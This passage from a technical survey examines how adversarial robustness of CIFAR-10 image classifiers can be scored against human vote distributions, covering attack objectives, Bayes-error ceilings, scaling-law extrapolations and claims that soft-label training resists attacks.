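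The last column is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the vote shares and the classifier's probabilities. To get the divergence, the two lists are averaged, and the mean is taken of how far each list is from that average. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. The flat classifier still scores 32%, nearly twice its overlap. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), a university's account of a study of disputed labels, reports that this kind of score can be misleadingly high.

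The study's researchers prefer soft micro F1, a relative of the overlap. They asked practising lawyers to compare the outputs of different models for classifying requests for legal help, then checked which automatic score ranked the training methods most like the lawyers did. Soft micro F1 did well. This is a sensible way to choose a score, but the study used one private legal dataset in which a text can have several labels, and nobody knows whether people judging attacked thumbnails would prefer the same score.

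*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which argues for reporting soft scores alongside accuracy, describes another option, the correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of the classifier's output. Entropy correlation would be a weak choice on its own for attacked images because it ignores which classes are involved. A classifier that divided the second image 55–45 between "ship" and "frog" would match the entropy of people's answers exactly.

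Accuracy and distance have also conflicted in experiments. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) tested networks that identify the script of old manuscripts. On transitional pages, where the expert preferred no single class, networks trained on single labels had an accuracy of 44%, against 24 to 28% for those trained on soft labels. But the single-label networks had a worse Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert's profile, at 0.386 against 0.271 to 0.275. The paper points out that the "correct" class on these pages is a convention, because calculating accuracy requires one even where the expert gave none.

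The comparison by distance isn't neutral either, since the soft-label networks were trained to reduce a similar distance. But flatter predictions alone don't seem to explain their advantage. Label smoothing, which moves some probability from the stored label to the other classes without using human answers, didn't improve divergence.

A tester can separate the effect of new reference labels from the effect of a better classifier. Pavlovic and colleagues first scored one digit classifier against both the original labels and the new human majority labels. They then kept the new labels fixed and compared classifiers with different training. Without the first step, a gain that comes entirely from correcting the test labels can look like an improvement in the classifier.

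### When the votes don't settle the truth

All these formulas treat the measured vote shares as exact, but shares based on five or ten people per image are imprecise. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) account for this uncertainty in the final score. They generate many possible distributions of expert opinion from the collected answers, score the classifier against each one, and average the results.

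Their version of accuracy is the probability that the classifier's answer is the leading class. If $b_i$ stands for the answers collected about image $i$ and $\lambda$ for a possible distribution, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Pr\left[f(z_i) = \arg\max_k \lambda_k \,\middle|\, b_i\right].$$

For the cat-or-dog image, this depends on how many people voted. The table assumes that every possible split of the vote was equally likely before anyone voted, and that the three images keep roughly the same vote shares throughout.

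| People per image | Votes for cat and dog | Probability that "dog" really leads | Score on the three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 to 9 | 33% | 44% |
| 51 | 28 to 23 | 24% | 41% |
| 100 | 55 to 45 | 16% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 550 to 450 | 0.1% | 33% |

With enough votes, the score falls to the ordinary single-label result, although 45% of people still see a dog. Expected agreement stays at about 45% however many people vote, because it gives credit for minority opinion, while the first score allows only for doubt about which answer leads. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and, as a partial remedy, also compare sets, giving credit only if the classifier's top two or three classes are the same set as the experts' top two or three. On the cat-or-dog image, a classifier that put dog first and cat second would then be right.

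Stutz and colleagues tried the method on photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses and ranked suggestions from several dermatologists. For one photograph, the main candidates for the leading diagnosis were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier listed both among its top three. Another left out melanoma, and its list contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of the simulated distributions.

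For at least a quarter of the photographs, it was far from certain which diagnosis ranked first. Across the whole test, accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable simulated distributions, a variation that an ordinary test would not show. Switching to the stricter comparison of sets lowered the scores drastically and changed the ranking of the classifiers.

The tester has to choose how to derive the distributions from the votes, and this choice affects the result. Applying a second statistical model to the same six dermatologists' rankings lowered the figure from 70% to 52%. Both models also have a setting for how much to trust the experts. Complete trust removes all the uncertainty, so high certainty doesn't prove that the labels are good. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the method seems most useful when only a few people have judged each attacked image.

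### An attack for each score

Robust accuracy is supposed to describe the worst image within the perturbation budget. A score based on human answers needs the same treatment. If $s$ is the credit for one image, the tester wants

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{z \text{ within budget of } x_i} s(z),$$

and the attacker has to look for the image with the least credit. For a distance such as cross-entropy, that means the largest distance. An attack built for another score will generally stop at the wrong image.

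| Score | Human data | Needed from the classifier | What the attack should look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | one label | answer | any other answer |
| Label-set accuracy | accepted classes | answer | an answer outside the set |
| Expected agreement | share of votes for each class | answer | the answer with the fewest votes |
| Cross-entropy, overlap or Jensen–Shannon | share of votes for each class | probability of each class | the greatest mismatch, whether or not the answer changes |
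| Accuracy as defined by Stutz and colleagues | number of votes for each class, and how far to trust them | answer | the answer least likely to lead |

The 45% in the three-image example may therefore be too high. An attack that uses the stored label "cat" succeeds as soon as the classifier predicts "dog", which still scores 0.45. A slightly longer search might have produced "ship", which scores 0. If so, the true worst-case expected agreement is 30%.

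A matching attack could aim at one class at a time, starting with the classes that got no votes. If it can't reach any of those, it moves on to the next least popular class. For CIFAR-10 this takes up to nine targeted attacks per image. The attacker must also include images on which the classifier's clean answer differs from the stored label, because an attack may still lower expected agreement on them. If the classifier calls the clean cat image a dog, robust accuracy already counts the image as an error, but expected agreement can still drop from 0.45 to zero.

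The mismatch is worse for scores that measure distance, such as cross-entropy. Suppose an attack on the horse image stops when the classifier gives "deer" slightly more probability than "horse", which still has 45%. The cross-entropy is 0.80, but it would be 4.61 if the attack continued until "horse" had 1%. Robust accuracy counts one error in both cases, so an attacker who only wants to change the answer has no reason to continue.

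An attack can also make a classifier's probabilities worse without changing its answer. If the probability it gives "frog" for a clear image of a frog drops from 95% to 51%, robust accuracy stays the same, but cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.67. AutoAttack finds no adversarial example for such an image. If a tester used the clean image instead, the distance score would not reflect the drop.

AutoAttack's four parts differ in how easily a tester could adapt them to human vote shares. According to Croce and colleagues, one part maximises cross-entropy with the stored label, so replacing that label with the vote shares gives it nearly the right objective. Another uses a measure of the gap between class scores that ignores their overall scale, so it is good at finding images that change the classifier's answer but not at finding the largest cross-entropy. FAB searches for the smallest change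 that alters the answer, so it ends where the classifier is undecided.

Even with a perfectly chosen objective, an attack can only bound a classifier's robustness. Croce and colleagues note that an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more failures. Likewise, the loss measured after an attack is only a lower bound on the worst loss.

### Old votes on a changed picture

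In the formulas, $h_i$ could come from votes on either the clean image or the attacked one. If the attack changed what people see, using votes on the clean image can reverse the judgment of the classifier.

Suppose 90% of people call a clean picture a horse and 10% a dog, and after the attack the answers are 55% horse, 40% dog and 5% deer. One classifier's probabilities shift exactly as people's answers do, while another still gives 90% to horse and 10% to dog. Measured against the old votes, the first has an overlap of 65% and the second 100%. Measured against the new votes, the figures swap. Using the old votes therefore gives the higher score to the classifier whose probabilities stayed the same when people's answers changed, which is the flaw that Pang and colleagues found in the usual robust error.

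A tester also cannot ask people about every picture an attack considers, since the attack may try hundreds of versions of one image. Instead, the tester can let the attack search using the votes already collected, then ask people about the final pictures. The score would be fair for those pictures but no longer guaranteed to be the worst case, because another picture within the budget might have fooled the classifier just as badly while changing people's answers less.

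Collecting new votes costs far more than reusing CIFAR-10H, but it can be done on a small scale. When Bartoldson and colleagues collected human labels for their classifier's failures, the web form included running figures for each judge's accuracy and "alignment with NN", presumably the share of the judge's answers that matched the neural network's. The average of this share over judges would be the expected agreement measured with new votes, though only on images that the classifier had failed on.

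### Who scores attacks this way

Collins and colleagues provide the clearest example of scoring attacked images against human soft labels. To compare the effects of different training labels, they measured cross-entropy after an attack instead of counting errors. They used two separate references: votes on 3,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10H, and the probabilities people had stated for 100 images in CIFAR-10S.

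They chose the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel value in a single step. For a budget $\epsilon$, the attacked image is

$$z = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Its objective is to increase the loss, which suits the score better than an objective of only changing the answer. But a single step is a crude search. Collins and colleagues also used a budget of 4, apparently out of 255, which is half the usual size.

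Measured against the CIFAR-10H votes, the networks' average cross-entropy on clean images was between 1.33 and 2.03, depending on the labels they were trained on. After the attack, it was between 8.75 and 15.46. A classifier that gave every class 10% would score 2.30 in both cases, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual. Every group of networks therefore did better than that classifier before the attack and far worse after it.

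On the 100 CIFAR-10S images, which are mostly disputed, the flat classifier would have had a lower loss than the networks even without an attack. The networks' losses there were between 2.56 and 4.46. They may still be useful, because a flat output gives no answer. The loss after the attack therefore depends more on how confidently a network errs than on how often. An average of 8.75 could come from moderately bad errors on most images or extreme ones on a minority, so it can't be converted into a number of wrong answers.

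Collins and colleagues also considered a stronger attack that takes many small steps, but dropped it because the resulting measure was "unstable". They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. A strong attack can push the probability of the human answer down to one in a billion, which adds 20.7 to the total for a single image, so a few such images can dominate the average. A bounded score such as overlap would avoid that problem. Few, if any, studies have since followed their approach, and no robustness study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made agreement with human votes its main score.

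Most of the new scoring proposals come from work that did not involve adversarial attacks. Singh and colleagues tested classifiers only on unaltered pictures and texts, and soft micro F1 and the expected accuracy of experts also come from tests without attacks. The scoring problem came up earlier in medicine, where Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues asked in *Discrepancy Ratio* how to evaluate a model when even the experts disagree about the images.

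Recent studies of adversarial attacks usually use "soft label" to mean a training label generated by a formula. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) gives the true class a value close to 1 and spreads the small remainder over the other classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) smooths the labels of easy classes more than those of hard ones to make robustness more even across classes. Both papers evaluate the trained classifiers by robust accuracy, without asking people how they would divide their votes among the classes.

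When these studies do include people, it is mostly to check that the attacked images are still recognisable, as in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. That study doesn't give a classifier credit for matching an answer that only a minority of people gave.

As of April 2026, RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, hadn't adopted any of the new scores. Its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables listed each classifier's accuracy on clean images, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. Other columns flagged possibly unreliable tests or covered extra training data, architecture and publication. Neither table had a column for label sets, human votes or the validity of attacked images.

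Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier still ranked first, at 73.71%. MeanSparse, an altered version of it, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the alteration, which put it second. So even the plain score depends on choosing a suitable attack, and scores that haven't had years of such testing would probably be easier to inflate.

Testers could try one of these alternatives without collecting new human answers at first. CIFAR-10H covers the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and RobustBench offers many of its classifiers for download. A tester could attack them with the expected-agreement objective and publish the result beside robust accuracy, with a warning that the votes come from clean images. The two scores should be close on most images, since Zhang and Evans put the label uncertainty of more than 80% of the test set below 0.1. Any change in the ranking would come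 mainly from the remaining images. ImageNet has label sets but no comparable collection of votes, so label-set accuracy is the only alternative testers could use today on its whole validation set.

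## Working out the highest robust score that is possible

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.71%, would be more impressive if no classifier could score much higher. Published estimates of the highest possible score range from 67% to over 90%, partly because they estimate different limits. Disagreement among people limits how often a classifier can agree with individual people, but it doesn't stop the classifier from matching the majority label on every image. The limit on robust accuracy is separate and depends on how close images with different labels are to each other.

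### What disagreement limits

Take a test set in which everyone agrees on 70% of the images, while on the other 30% the most common answer gets 85% of the votes. The highest possible expected agreement, which comes from always giving the most common answer, is

$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.85 = 95.5\%.$$

But a classifier that does this also matches the majority label on every image. If the stored labels are the majority labels, its accuracy is 100%, and it stays at 100% under attack as long as its answers don't change.

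The missing 4.5% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach if each image's label came from one randomly chosen person. If $p(k|x)$ is the probability that image $x$ gets label $k$, the Bayes error is

$$\beta = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left(1 - \max_k p(k|x)\right).$$

People gave CIFAR-10's test images their stored label 95% of the time on average, so the Bayes error for those votes is about 5%. That figure can't be used to work out the highest possible score on the stored labels, because those labels are fixed.

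### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error without training a classifier or using the images. When there are only two classes, the estimate is the smaller of the two vote shares for each image, averaged over the dataset.

To apply this to CIFAR-10H, they sorted the ten classes into two groups in four ways, for example land animals and land vehicles against everything found in water or sky. Grouping hides many disputes, because people who disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog count as agreeing if both classes are in the same group. The two-group estimates are therefore too low for the ten-class task. These estimates were also lower than the 3.48% that Ishida and colleagues found for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing for which they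 collected votes themselves.

A strong classifier, a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error in all four groupings, which looked impossible. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that it had learned quirks of the test set. They replaced test images that had near-copies in the training set, then tried an entirely new test set, and the error rose but stayed below the estimate.

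Ishida and colleagues explain that the stored labels and the votes come from different processes. CIFAR-10's makers searched the web for a class name, shrank the pictures and had people remove the wrong ones. The voters in CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes, which is harder. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the votes, its error was at or slightly above the Bayes error. So the classifier had nearly reached the limit for agreeing with the voters, but that limit does not apply to the stored labels.

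Careless votes raise the estimate too. If people click the wrong class 2% of the time, the estimated ten-class Bayes error is 2% even when every picture is clear.

Having few votes per image biases the estimate in the opposite direction. With a single vote, the smaller share is always zero, however ambiguous the image is. The table shows the average estimate for three true splits.

| True share of the less common answer | 1 vote | 5 votes | 51 votes |
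|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 0% | 29.8% | 39.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 31.3% | 44.4% |

With about 51 votes per image, the bias in CIFAR-10H must be small, because it matters only for images with nearly even splits, and there are few of those. However, for 10,000 images with 51 votes each, the original proof guarantees only that the bias is below 41 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an estimate of a few percent. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias can shrink much faster as votes are added, depending on how well separated the two classes are.

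An exact correction is also possible if the tester knows from another source which class really leads on each image. They can then average the vote shares of the other class, and the random errors cancel out. But this knowledge is hard to get for closely disputed images.

More votes don't help if the soft labels are distorted, for instance because people overstate their confidence. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the labels, so that 70% of the images given a 70% chance of being a cat are cats, isn't enough to guarantee the correct Bayes error. Suppose half the images are cats, half are dogs, and all are unambiguous. A soft label of 50% for every image is then calibrated, but it gives a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which adjusts the soft labels without reversing their order. They prove that with enough data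 it gives the correct Bayes error under a weaker assumption than the earlier method needed. It doesn't help in this example, because the labels are all the same and there is no order to preserve.

### When two classes are within reach of each other

Robust accuracy can have a limit below 100% even if everyone agrees about every image. If each image were a single number, with cats spread evenly between 0 and 1 and dogs between 1 and 2, the Bayes error would be zero, because a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 1 is always right. But if an attacker can move each image by up to 0.1, they can push every cat above 0.9 and every dog below 1.1 across the boundary. These make up 10% of all images, and moving the boundary doesn't help, so robust accuracy with inherited labels can't exceed 90%.

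If the dogs started at 1.3 instead, the gap would be wider than twice the budget, so a classifier that switched labels halfway across it would score 100% under attack. It would still score 100% if one person in five mislabelled each image, although expected agreement could then be at most 80%.

The 90% limit also depends on using inherited labels. Under the error-region definition, the first classifier has no errors left.

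*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* quantifies this kind of overlap for real datasets. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget makes the classifier's answer wrong. The paper treats robustness as a change to the data. If a classifier must give the same answer all around an image, the image in effect gives its label to every point within the budget. Each class then spreads into its surroundings, and a point near a boundary may receive both labels.

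The paper proves that blurring can't lower the Bayes error. Blurring raises it from 8.54% to 9.24% in Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% in another artificial dataset where the classes alternate more finely. To calculate the limit on robust accuracy, the paper counts every image too close to a boundary as a failure and adds the remaining label uncertainty elsewhere. The limit for Moons is 85.72%, and certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the limit is 67.49%, and the paper's own classifier reached 60.12%. The estimated Bayes error of CIFAR-10 before blurring was at most 5.2%, so most of the 32.5 points between the limit and 100% come from the supposed closeness of the classes.

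The proof assumes that the distribution of each class is known. This is true for Moons, but for CIFAR-10 the researchers had to estimate it. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 numbers per image and only a few thousand images per class, the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps, and wide bumps overlap even where no real images do.

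Test results also suggest that the CIFAR-10 figure is wrong. The bound is supposed to apply to any classifier, certified or not, and a classifier's robust score cannot fall as the budget shrinks. Yet the classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues scored 73.71%, above the bound, at 8/255, which is four times the budget used for the bound. AutoAttack can miss attacks that exist, but it would have to have missed them on more than 600 images to explain the gap. A poor density estimate is a more likely explanation.

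Another theorem in the paper gives a stricter limit because it requires the classifier's answer to match every label that an image could have. This theorem shows most clearly how disagreement is confused with robustness. Under this requirement, no classifier can be robust on an image with two possible labels, even if one of them has a probability of 1%. If we took the CIFAR-10H votes as the possible labels, robust accuracy could be no higher than about 34%, the share of images on which everyone agreed. The paper acknowledges that tests in practice compare the answer with one fixed label, and it derives the 67.49% for that case. It also reports that a stricter test, which checks the true labels of neighbouring images too, cuts the certified score on Moons from 84.24% to practically zero as the test set grows. It says the robustness requirement may need rethinking.

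The highest possible robust score is higher when a classifier has to withstand most changes within the budget instead of all of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relates the lowest possible error in this case to blurring over a much smaller neighbourhood.

### Whether the classes of real datasets overlap

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang and others, 2020) found that the classes in common image datasets are well separated compared with the usual budgets. If every two images with different labels are more than twice the budget apart, some classifier gets all of them right under attack, as in the example with the wide gap. One such classifier gives every point the label of the nearest image in the dataset.

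*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* replies that some Bayes error is inevitable because taking or compressing a photograph loses information, and cites the votes in CIFAR-10H as evidence. Those votes show that people disagree about single images, but not that a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are within 4/255 of each other, which a low ceiling on robust accuracy at 2/255 would require.

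The theorems are compatible with separated classes, since blurring leaves the Bayes error at zero if the gap between classes is wide enough. The disagreement is about CIFAR-10, where one side measured distances between actual images and the other estimated densities between them. For the images in the dataset, the distances are the better evidence, and they give no reason to expect a ceiling of 67%.

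Even if the classes in a dataset are far apart, they may not be far apart among all the pictures that someone might take. A larger collection could contain a cat and a dog much closer together. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people saw a dog in some attacked images that were within 8/255 of a horse. Those attacked images weren't in the dataset, so measuring distances between its images couldn't have revealed the problem. Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, we may not know how to train it. Copying the label of the nearest training image is robust on the training images, but it classifies new photographs poorly.

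### A ceiling for classifiers that make mistakes

Zhang and Evans look for a limit on the kind of classifier that training actually produces. They score attacked images by their true labels, so a perfect classifier would have no ceiling. But suppose a classifier gets at least a share $\alpha$ of clean images wrong. An attacker then succeeds on every image that is within the budget of one of these errors. The classifier is most robust if its errors are all in a region $E$ with as few other images nearby as possible, which gives a ceiling of

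$$1 - \min_{E:\,\Pr(E) \geq \alpha} \Pr\left[x \text{ is within the budget of } E\right].$$

This is the intrinsic robustness of the task for classifiers with that error rate. Earlier researchers had estimated it without using labels. Zhang and Evans use an example of two round clusters, one per class, to show the problem with this. Robustness is highest when the errors are at the far edge of a cluster, where the images are all obvious cases that any sensible classifier would get right. Real classifiers make their mistakes near the boundary, where small changes can turn more images into errors.

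To rule out such unrealistic regions, they use label uncertainty, the measure that gave 0.85 for the image whose labels were split 55–40 between cat and dog. It runs from 0, when everyone gives the stored label, to 2, when everyone agrees on one other class. A region's label uncertainty is the average over its images.

Zhang and Evans trained several kinds of networks on CIFAR-10, saved each one repeatedly during training, and compared the images it got wrong with random sets of test images. The misclassified images had higher label uncertainty, and the difference grew as the networks became more accurate. For the robust classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard, the average label uncertainty of misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

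The difference is clear, but 0.23 is still low. An image scores 1 or more only if another class has at least as many votes as the stored label, so at most 23% of these errors can be on such images. In the remaining errors, people favoured the stored label.

Zhang and Evans compute the new ceiling by requiring the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They search for the best region on half the test set, placing boxes around images one at a time, and check the result on the other half. For classifiers with about 5% clean error, the ceilings on the second half were as follows.

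| Budget | Ceiling without labels | Ceiling with label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |

At the usual budget, label uncertainty makes little difference to the ceiling on robust accuracy, but at 8% clean error it lowers the ceiling from 90% to about 82%. The best robust classifier at the time had roughly 8% clean error and a robust accuracy of 66%, so label uncertainty accounted for about a third of the gap between it and the 90% ceiling.

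The 82% ceiling doesn't apply to every later classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier gets only 6.3% of clean images wrong, so its ceiling should be higher. The search may also have missed a better region, in which case the true ceiling is above 82% even for classifiers with 8% error. The figures Zhang and Evans call upper bounds are therefore only estimates.

They also tested letting a classifier abstain on the most uncertain images. One robust classifier had 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy. When it abstained on the 200 test images (2%) with a label uncertainty above 0.7, these rose to 90.3% and 60.4%. The rise in robust accuracy implies that the classifier had failed under attack on about 170 of those images. If it had failed on all 200, robust accuracy would have risen to 60.7%.

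Abstaining therefore removes mostly failures. But the classifier failed on about 4,050 images, and these 170 are only 4% of them, so the most disputed images can't be the main direct reason for its low score. They might have a larger indirect effect if clear images fail because an uncertain one is within the allowed perturbation, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The abstention rule also needs human votes on every image, which a deployed classifier wouldn't have. Zhang and Evans tried to find the uncertain images from a trained network's probabilities, but the result matched human uncertainty only weakly.

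### Extrapolating from larger classifiers

A ceiling can also come from watching how fast classifiers improve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sets of 5 to 100 million computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. They tested the networks on attacked images and fitted several formulas. For training images as good as real ones, the main one is

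$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. With an unlimited network and unlimited data, the first two terms vanish and a loss of 0.48 remains. To convert this into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the results of their networks:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L.$$

A loss of 0.48 then corresponds to 89.8%, which matches the published limit of about 90%. Applying the same line to the remaining losses from the other fits gives a wider range.

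| Formula | Quality of the training images | Remaining loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main formula | as good as real ones | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Main formula, fitted to more of the runs | as good as real ones | 0.49 | 89.0% |
| Alternative that allows for overfitting to poor images | as good as real ones | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Main formula | a good existing generator | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Alternative | a good existing generator | 0.55 | 84.5% |

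These accuracies are for an attack that is slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which would lower them by about a point.

Extending the straight line is the weakest step. The line puts the 73.71% classifier at a loss of about 0.7, so reaching 0.48 means extending it well beyond any network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The line also reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34 and exceeds 100% at lower losses, so the real relationship must bend somewhere. Nobody knows whether it bends before the loss falls to 0.48.

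All the networks had the same basic design and training method, so even a perfect extrapolation would describe only classifiers built that way. A different method might leave a smaller remaining loss, so 90% isn't a limit for every possible classifier, unlike the 95.5% in the first example. For the current method, computing time is a more immediate obstacle than that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available to them.

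They point out that their limit is close to their estimate for people, 90.46%, and give a plausible explanation. If attacks change about a tenth of the images so much that they no longer fit their labels, neither people nor classifiers can score above 90% except by luck. The human answers show that the test does contain such images, which a scaling law alone couldn't have shown.

But the match between the two numbers is weak evidence for the explanation, because both could easily have come out several points lower. If people mislabelled 5% of the images they weren't shown, the human figure would drop to 86.8%, which is also the alternative formula's prediction. The two numbers also concern different images. People judged attacks on a classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the limit is for a hypothetical classifier, and attacks on that classifier would produce different images.

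A more direct test of this explanation would be to have people label the failures of several increasingly strong classifiers. If invalid images cause the ceiling, the number of them should level off near a tenth of the test set as classifiers improve, while the number of valid failures keeps falling. So far, invalid images have been counted for only one classifier, which had 727 of them, or 7.3% of the test set.

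## Checking claims that soft-label training resists attacks

Researchers have used human votes to train classifiers as well as to score them. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues reported that training on the votes in CIFAR-10H "confers robustness to adversarial attacks", but their attack results support a much weaker claim. Later papers still cite the result. For example, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits the experiment with "robustness gains".

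### One step against many

Peterson and colleagues attacked the eight networks they had trained further on CIFAR-10 test images. They compared the versions trained on stored labels with those trained on human votes. The first attack was the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), with a budget of 4, presumably out of 255. They scored the results against the stored labels.

| Network | Accuracy after training on stored labels | Accuracy after training on votes | Cross-entropy, stored labels | Cross-entropy, votes |
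|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Average of all eight | 20.8% | 24.5% | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Training on votes lowered the cross-entropy of every network, by half on average. Accuracy rose for five networks, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Five against two is weak evidence by itself, since seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. But the three largest changes in accuracy, of 8, 11 and 12 points, were all increases.

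The second attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the budget. It reduced accuracy to 0% for every network trained on stored labels and to 1% for every network trained on votes. Both attacks had the same budget, so a successful attack existed for nearly all the images in the Wide ResNet's 35%, and FGSM missed it.

Peterson and colleagues still saw an advantage under PGD. The cross-entropy of the networks trained on votes rose more slowly over the attack's steps and soon levelled off, so they concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack. But an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can stop as soon as the answer changes. The effort is therefore the number of steps, or the smallest budget, needed to change the answer, and a cross-entropy curve measures neither.

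Peterson and colleagues had expected PGD to succeed because none of the networks had been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. For comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a small network with adversarial training keeps 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the perturbation budget that left Peterson and colleagues' networks with 1%.

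Adversarial training with a weak attack doesn't help much. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on FGSM images at 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### How the loss can fall while the answers stay wrong

Soft-label training cut the Shake-Shake network's cross-entropy by almost half but left its accuracy unchanged. Lower confidence alone could explain this drop. Suppose a network calls an attacked frog a bird, and its raw score for "bird" is 8 points above its score for each of the other nine classes. Halving every raw score cuts the cross-entropy from 8.0 to 4.2, but the network still answers "bird".

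Training on votes pushes a network toward smaller gaps between its class scores (logits). With a stored label, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the right class and the others grows, so the loss sets no limit on the gap. If people split 90–10 between two classes, the loss is lowest when the gap between those two is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

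That is useful if a system passes doubtful images to a person, but it isn't robustness in today's sense, which concerns how many answers stay right. The result is modest even as a measure of confidence. Under FGSM, only two of the eight networks trained on votes had a cross-entropy below 2.30, which is what a classifier scores by giving every class 10%.

Scoring by the stored label gives no credit for answers such as "automobile" for the delivery van, so it could have hidden a benefit of training on the human votes. The PGD result would still be poor if such answers got credit. People chose something other than the stored label only 5% of the time on average, so expected agreement would have been at most about 6% even if every wrong answer had been the most popular alternative.

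### Softer labels without human information

Collins and colleagues tested whether the probabilities people stated for CIFAR-10S had a similar effect. They trained three kinds of network from scratch on 7,000 images, five times each, changing the labels of only 900 images and keeping the stored labels for the rest. They again attacked with FGSM, but this time used the human votes as the reference.

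| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy after the attack, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Stored labels | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random labels | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform labels | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 8.8 ± 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10S probabilities | 8.9 ± 1.6 |

Probabilities from about six people per image worked as well as votes from about 51. But the uniform labels, which presumably give every class the same probability and so contain no information about the image, produced about four fifths of that improvement. The interval for the stored labels is also wide enough to overlap all the others. The experiment therefore can't show that information from people, rather than softness alone, caused the improvement.

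The stated probabilities had a clearer advantage when training used only one person's answer per image. The cross-entropy after the attack was then 12.6, compared with 19.2 for a single CIFAR-10H vote, and the intervals were far apart. But one vote is a hard label, so this too compares soft labels with hard ones. In another test, Collins and colleagues kept the two classes each person thought most likely but split the probability evenly between them. This made hardly any difference under attack (8.6 against 8.4), so the exact probabilities don't seem to have mattered much.

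In their attack tests, Peterson and colleagues compared the votes only with stored labels, so they had no control for softness. On clean images they had compared the votes with several other soft labels, including class averages and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Label smoothing, which softens labels by a formula, seems to achieve little against a strong attack. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) reports a 2.12% improvement from it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

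### When a training image inherits the wrong label

A better reason to expect soft labels to help comes from adversarial training, which creates an attacked version of each training image and gives it the clean image's label. If the attack has made a horse look partly like a dog, the network is still trained to predict "horse" with complete certainty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as a form of label noise.

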